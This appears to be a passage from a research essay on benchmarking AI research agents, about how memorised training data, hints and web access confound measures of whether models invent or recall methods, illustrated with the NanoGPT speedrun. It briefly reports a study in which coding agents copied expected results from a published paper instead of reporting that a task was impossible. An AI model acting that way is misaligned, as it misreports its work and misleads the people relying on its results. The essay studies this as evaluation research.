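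Each source should supply several ideas per task, and each implementer should attempt every idea more than once. Variation between attempts at the same idea would show how much the result depends on the program the agent happens to write, which Ning and colleagues call the implementation lottery. With only one attempt per idea, a poor implementation could make a good idea look bad.

This design is feasible with agents as implementers. Four sources, four implementers, ten tasks, three ideas per source and three attempts at each idea make 1,440 runs, about a fifth of the number in the speedrun study. Human implementers could cover only a small part of the design. At about 100 hours per project, even one agent idea and one human idea for each of ten tasks would take them 2,000 hours.

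The hardest problem is that researchers revise their ideas as they see results, and a design that hands over a finished idea leaves this out. MLE-Ideator lets the adviser respond to results, but the advice then depends on what the coder has already done, so the design no longer tests the two abilities separately. A compromise would be to save a set of half-finished projects, ask every source of ideas for the next step on each, and have every implementer continue from the same saved point.

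## Whether success without hints is discovery or memory

Every comparison between hint levels assumes that an agent without a hint doesn't already know the human solution. If the solution was in the model's training data, the agent has a kind of hint even when the benchmark gives it none.

Suppose the agent in the invented example, which has a good idea in 20 percent of runs, also remembers the human idea in half of the other runs. Its chance of having a good idea rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and its score without a hint from 0.12 to 0.26. If it also remembers some of the code, r might rise from 0.4 to 0.7, with or without the hint.

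| What the agent remembers | No hint | With hint | Gain | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| The idea, in half of the other runs | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| The idea and some of the code | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Remembering only the idea halves the gain, so a researcher would overestimate the agent's ability to come up with ideas. Remembering some of the code as well brings the gain almost back to its original size, so a large gain doesn't prove that the agent remembered nothing. Remembering both also halves the shortfall, so the agent seems much better at implementation than it would be on a new problem.

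A hint can also trigger memories, so the same hint can give two models very different amounts of information. The hint "Use the Muon optimizer" gives little help to a model that has never seen Muon, but a model that has read the code may be able to write out most of it.

### The speedrun's public solutions

Contestants created the *Modded-NanoGPT* repository in June 2024, and by February 2025 other programmers had made 241 copies of it. A single late script contains most of the earlier improvements, so a model could have learned them without seeing the whole history.

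The contestants announced Muon on October 4, 2024, and the last record in the benchmark dates from January 26, 2025. The next table compares the contest's history with the training cutoffs (the dates when the training data end) of four models from 2026.

| Model | Training cutoff | Human records public by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | May 2024 | Only the 45-minute starting script |
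| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | All 21 in the benchmark, including Muon |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2025 | All 21 in the benchmark, including Muon |
| Kimi K3 | March 2026 (inferred) | Nearly all of the 77 set by that month |

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and *Reconstruction* gives the other two. May 2024 seems early for a 2026 model, so the first row may be wrong.

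The models in the benchmark's original hint experiment were older. OpenAI lists a cutoff of October 2023 for o3-mini, before the contest began, and Google lists January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the solutions were already public. Without hints, Gemini still did no better than o3-mini, and its scores on the Muon task gave no sign that it had got Muon working. Memory of the contest probably did little to raise the no-hint scores in that experiment, perhaps because the solutions were still too new to appear often in training data.

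This is less reassuring for newer models. If Kimi K3 did well on the 19 tasks without hints, it would be hard to tell whether it had worked out the answers or recalled them from its training data.

Muon offers one way to detect when a model is remembering. Its main routine repeatedly applies a polynomial with the coefficients 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, which its developers chose partly by experiment. Other values also work, and a contestant on the track for a larger model retuned them in February 2025. An agent might invent the general method independently, but if it writes those exact numbers without a hint or web access, it is almost certainly remembering them. Different numbers would be much weaker evidence of discovery, since an agent can remember the method and still choose its own settings.

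### Recent papers and blocked pages

An agent can recall a known solution from its training data or find it online during the test. ResearchGym has a safeguard against each. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose 2025 conference papers, which they expected to be newer than the main models' training data. They also limited the agents' web search to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses related to the papers, including those of preprint copies, code repositories and project pages.

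The safeguards have gaps. Three of the five papers come from ICLR 2025, which posted submissions online for review in autumn 2024, long before the conference and around the time of the search cutoff. The agents could also use Semantic Scholar, a service for following citations and downloading papers, and Hugging Face, a site that hosts trained models. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the date filter and the blocked addresses as part of the web search, so an agent may have been able to reach a withheld paper by looking up which papers cited an older method.

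The agents' behavior is better evidence that little leaked. The researchers examined more than 20 runs on the continual learning task, and in every one the agent combined the same two familiar techniques. An agent that remembered or found the paper would presumably have tried the paper's method at least once. The only unaided run that beat a withheld method was on the time-series task, and it also used a different approach from the paper's. The agent may have taken that approach from another paper, but human researchers borrow from papers too.

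Using recent papers also helps only until models with later training cutoffs are released. All five withheld methods had been public for months by Kimi K3's inferred cutoff. To keep the no-hint condition free of methods a model may have seen in training, the benchmark's developers would have to replace its tasks about as often as companies replace their models, and each task takes considerable manual work to build.

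### Papers newer than the model

*Reconstruction*, which asks models to recover a paper's idea from its bibliography, compares papers from before and after a cutoff. Of its 643 papers, 236 first became public after March 22, 2026, the latest cutoff among the seven models tested.

That date is an estimate for Kimi K3, because the developers didn't know its real cutoff. They took its release date and subtracted 116 days, the shortest gap between cutoff and release among the three models with known cutoffs. This is the cautious choice, but Kimi K3's gap could be even shorter.

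The best single model had a match rate of 12.4 percent on the newer papers, compared with about 14.5 percent on all papers. The four-model tournament's rate was 31.1 percent on the newer papers and 36.0 percent on all papers. Match rates were higher on the older papers than on the newer ones, by an average of 2.7 points for the seven single models and by 8.5 points for the tournament.

Memory could explain these differences, but so could the different mixes of fields in the two groups of papers. In machine learning, the older papers often had no advantage.

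Gemini 3.1 Pro's results allow a simple check that doesn't depend on the estimated date. Only 5.1 percent of the papers were public before its cutoff, yet its average match rate was 8.9 percent. Even if all five of its proposals had matched on every one of those older papers, that would account for only about five points of the rate. Usually only one proposal per paper can match, so a more realistic limit is about one point. Most of Gemini's matches must therefore have come from something other than memory of the papers, although the bibliographies revealed a lot.

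### Asking an agent to name the paper

Alizadeh and colleagues used a more direct test. They gave agents the code and data behind 54 social science papers, with identifying details removed, and asked them to reproduce the results. As a separate check, they asked the agents to identify each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the same material.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got all four right for six of the 54 papers (11.1 percent). It identified the title for 18.5 percent and the year for 48.1 percent. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, fully identified none and usually answered that it didn't know. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents rarely recognized the papers and probably worked mainly from the code and data, but say the models may have had partial exposure to some studies.

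A model's failure to name a paper is weak evidence that it doesn't know the paper's method. A good method spreads into other people's code, tutorials and later papers, often without the paper's title. Developers have used Muon to train several large models, so a model could learn it without seeing the speedrun. Naming a paper from anonymous code is also harder than recalling a method when a problem calls for it. Many programmers can write rotary embeddings from memory but couldn't name the paper that introduced them.

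The reverse error is possible too, because a model may recognize a famous study but remember nothing about its method of analysis. A better test would describe the problem and ask the model for several solutions, without letting it run code. If the withheld method came up repeatedly, with details that the problem didn't suggest, the no-hint condition would be suspect. Such a test still couldn't fully separate a remembered method from an obvious one, which is why arbitrary details like Muon's coefficients are such useful evidence of memory.

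Alizadeh and colleagues also compared results for papers published before and after each model's cutoff. Claude Code answered 93.3 percent of tasks correctly for the older papers and 96.2 percent for the newer ones, while Codex scored 62.9 and 62.5 percent. But this comparison is a weak test of memory. The agents already had the original code, so remembering a method would have helped them little, and Claude Code's scores left almost no room for improvement. Memory could matter much more when an agent has to find the method itself.

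Another of their experiments does show how an agent can use an available answer instead of doing the work. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to report this. Both agents always did so when they had only the available code and data. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90.0 percent, apparently because they copied the expected number from the paper. A model that remembered the number could give it without seeing the paper, but the perfect scores without the paper suggest that these two agents didn't.

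### Records that don't exist yet

In the live speedrun, an agent that starts from the current record can't have memorized the next one, because nobody has set it yet. But METR notes that the ideas behind the next record may still be in the training data, since contestants often take techniques from published papers and software libraries.

Starting from the current record also makes it harder to score well with standard techniques, because contestants have already used most of them. An agent that starts from an old script can improve it a lot by adding well-known techniques. Such gains may affect the work of Si and colleagues (2026), who built a system that carries out research ideas automatically and tested it on training language models. Garikaparthi and colleagues rate the tasks in that work as only partly protected against contamination.

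METR lists the four main-track records that the official history credited to AI systems by April 2026, and *Aster* gives the size of the first three gains.

| Record | System | Time saved | Main changes | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | Hiverge | 1.3% | Division of work between processors; control of shortcut connections in the model | Code and model design |
| 60 | Locus | 0.9% | Combined steps in calculating the loss | Code |
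| 69 | Aster | 1.6% | Faster memory access | Code |
| 72 | Station | not given | Higher minimum learning rate; shorter texts early in training | Training method |

Locus and Aster changed how the processors carry out the calculations, not the training method. Both worked on kernels, the small programs that run directly on a graphics processor. Locus merged several operations into one kernel. In February 2026, Aster reorganized how existing kernels load data and removed repeated calculations. It needed only eight rounds of changing and testing the program.

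These are standard ways to speed up a program, and the models behind the systems surely knew them. The new part was finding where they would still help in a script that dozens of people had already optimized, so the success combines memory and discovery, much as it would for a human engineer.

Station, built by Dualverse AI, made the clearest change to training. It also found a bug that people had missed for months: the compiled program was ignoring the setting that controls how much text attention covers. No training data could have contained that discovery, although finding a bug is different from inventing a method.

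METR sorted all 77 records by how original their ideas were and found that none of the four AI records contained a deep or newly invented idea; each imported or adapted a known technique. The human records were often no more original, so this doesn't necessarily show a limit on what AI systems can think of. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 of the 31-fold speedup between May 2024 and March 2026 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to invented ones.

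Inventions became more common after the first 20 records and account for 33 percent of the later ones. If each AI record had a one-in-three chance of being an invention, there would be about a 20 percent chance that none of the four was one. METR likewise concludes that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

### A faster script outside the record history

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) also improved on a live record, but their result is not among the four in the official history. They started from the leading script of August 2025, which took 175.2 seconds on their machines. OpenAI's o3 wrote about 900 variations, building on the better ones, and the fastest took 172.68 seconds, 1.4 percent less.

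The main improvement was to use bfloat16, a 16-bit format, to store the weight matrices that Muon adjusts. Contestants had used the format for other parts of the model since November 2024, and Muon already did its central calculation in it. In April 2025, a record on the track for a larger model had also included a mixed-precision version of Muon. The change extended a familiar technique to another part of the model and is best classed as code-level optimization.

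The evidence for the record is also weaker than the contest normally requires. The winning script was the fastest of several hundred candidates, and its loss was 3.280, right at the limit. The contest waives its significance test for changes that affect only the speed of the calculations, but storing weights less precisely can change what the model learns. Repeated runs would show whether the average loss stays within the limit.

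For the first 20 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked o3 to improve the code. After that, they asked it to describe a creative idea in words before programming it. More scripts failed after the switch, but the ones that worked were faster. This fits the suspicion that agents often choose ideas they can easily implement, and that pushing them toward bolder ones makes their code fail more often. But the later scripts also started from better earlier ones, so the new instructions may not fully explain the speedup.

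Other models produced stranger ideas in shorter runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro designed a block that estimates each token's difficulty and uses more computation on the harder ones. GPT-5 proposed dividing the text between parts of the attention mechanism to reduce repeated work. Both programs ran, but Jin and colleagues don't consider either idea groundbreaking. o3's fastest script came from the plainer change in number format.

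### Newer records and borrowed ideas

AI systems have continued to improve on the contest's records. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that work by the company Recursive had cut the main-track time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a 3.0 percent reduction and a larger one than those of Hiverge, Locus or Aster. METR's classification doesn't cover this result because it came after METR's count.

The optimizer track gives better evidence about training methods, because contestants there can change only the optimizer and closely related settings. Prime Intellect's agents set records on it in May 2026, and the company traced most of their ideas to variations of Muon that people had recently published. Claude's best entry, for instance, used Contra-Muon, which the agent found in a public submission.

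The agent read the idea during the run, so it neither invented nor remembered it. Public submissions served as uncontrolled hints, which the agents seem to have needed. Neither agent beat the baseline when every idea had to be new, though poor testing may be part of the reason. Prime Intellect saw agents try a new optimizer without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, and suspects that they rejected some good ideas as a result.

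Turning off the internet, as Prime Intellect did in a later comparison of 18 models, prevents this kind of borrowing, but a newer model can still remember submissions that were public before its cutoff. Claude Fable 5's strong result in that comparison is therefore good evidence of what the agent can do alone, but weaker evidence that it thought of the methods itself.

### What live records leave out

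A record shows that one attempt succeeded, but not how many failed. An agent that improves the script in half its attempts and one that does so once in a thousand can each have a single entry in the history. A record therefore shows that an agent sometimes has a useful idea and implements it, but gives no estimate of q or r in the formula.

Prime Intellect is unusually open about this and published the logs of about 10,000 training runs from the May experiment. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs in the later comparison, but ranks each model by its best result. According to METR, the developers of the four systems on the main track didn't disclose how much computing power their searches used, so nobody can compare their costs with those of human contestants. METR (2026) later estimated very roughly that each further 1 percent improvement takes $2,500 of human labor.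 By that measure, Aster's 1.6 percent improvement would take about $4,000 of human labor, but it is unknown whether Aster achieved it for less.

The human contribution is just as hard to judge. Each of the four main-track records also credits a person, who may have only started the agent or may have suggested the winning approach. Prime Intellect's researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but some interventions mattered. Early on, they had to remind the agents to keep improving after beating their first target. Claude also stopped several times to wait for instructions, and it found Contra-Muon only after the researchers restarted it.

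Live records also have no hinted condition, since no one can write hints for a solution that doesn't exist yet. Once someone sets a record, researchers can write hints for it and test models whose training ended before then. The speedrun offers plenty of material for such tests. Its record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds over three months in 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements had appeared only in the contest's repository.

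The 2025 records came after the listed cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6 and before the inferred cutoff of Kimi K3. Researchers could run both models, without web access, on these records and on the 21 older ones that both may have seen. If Kimi K3's advantage without hints were much larger on the 2025 records than on the older ones, memory would be a likely reason. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 the hints for the 2025 records would then show how much the ideas help a model that couldn't have read them beforehand.
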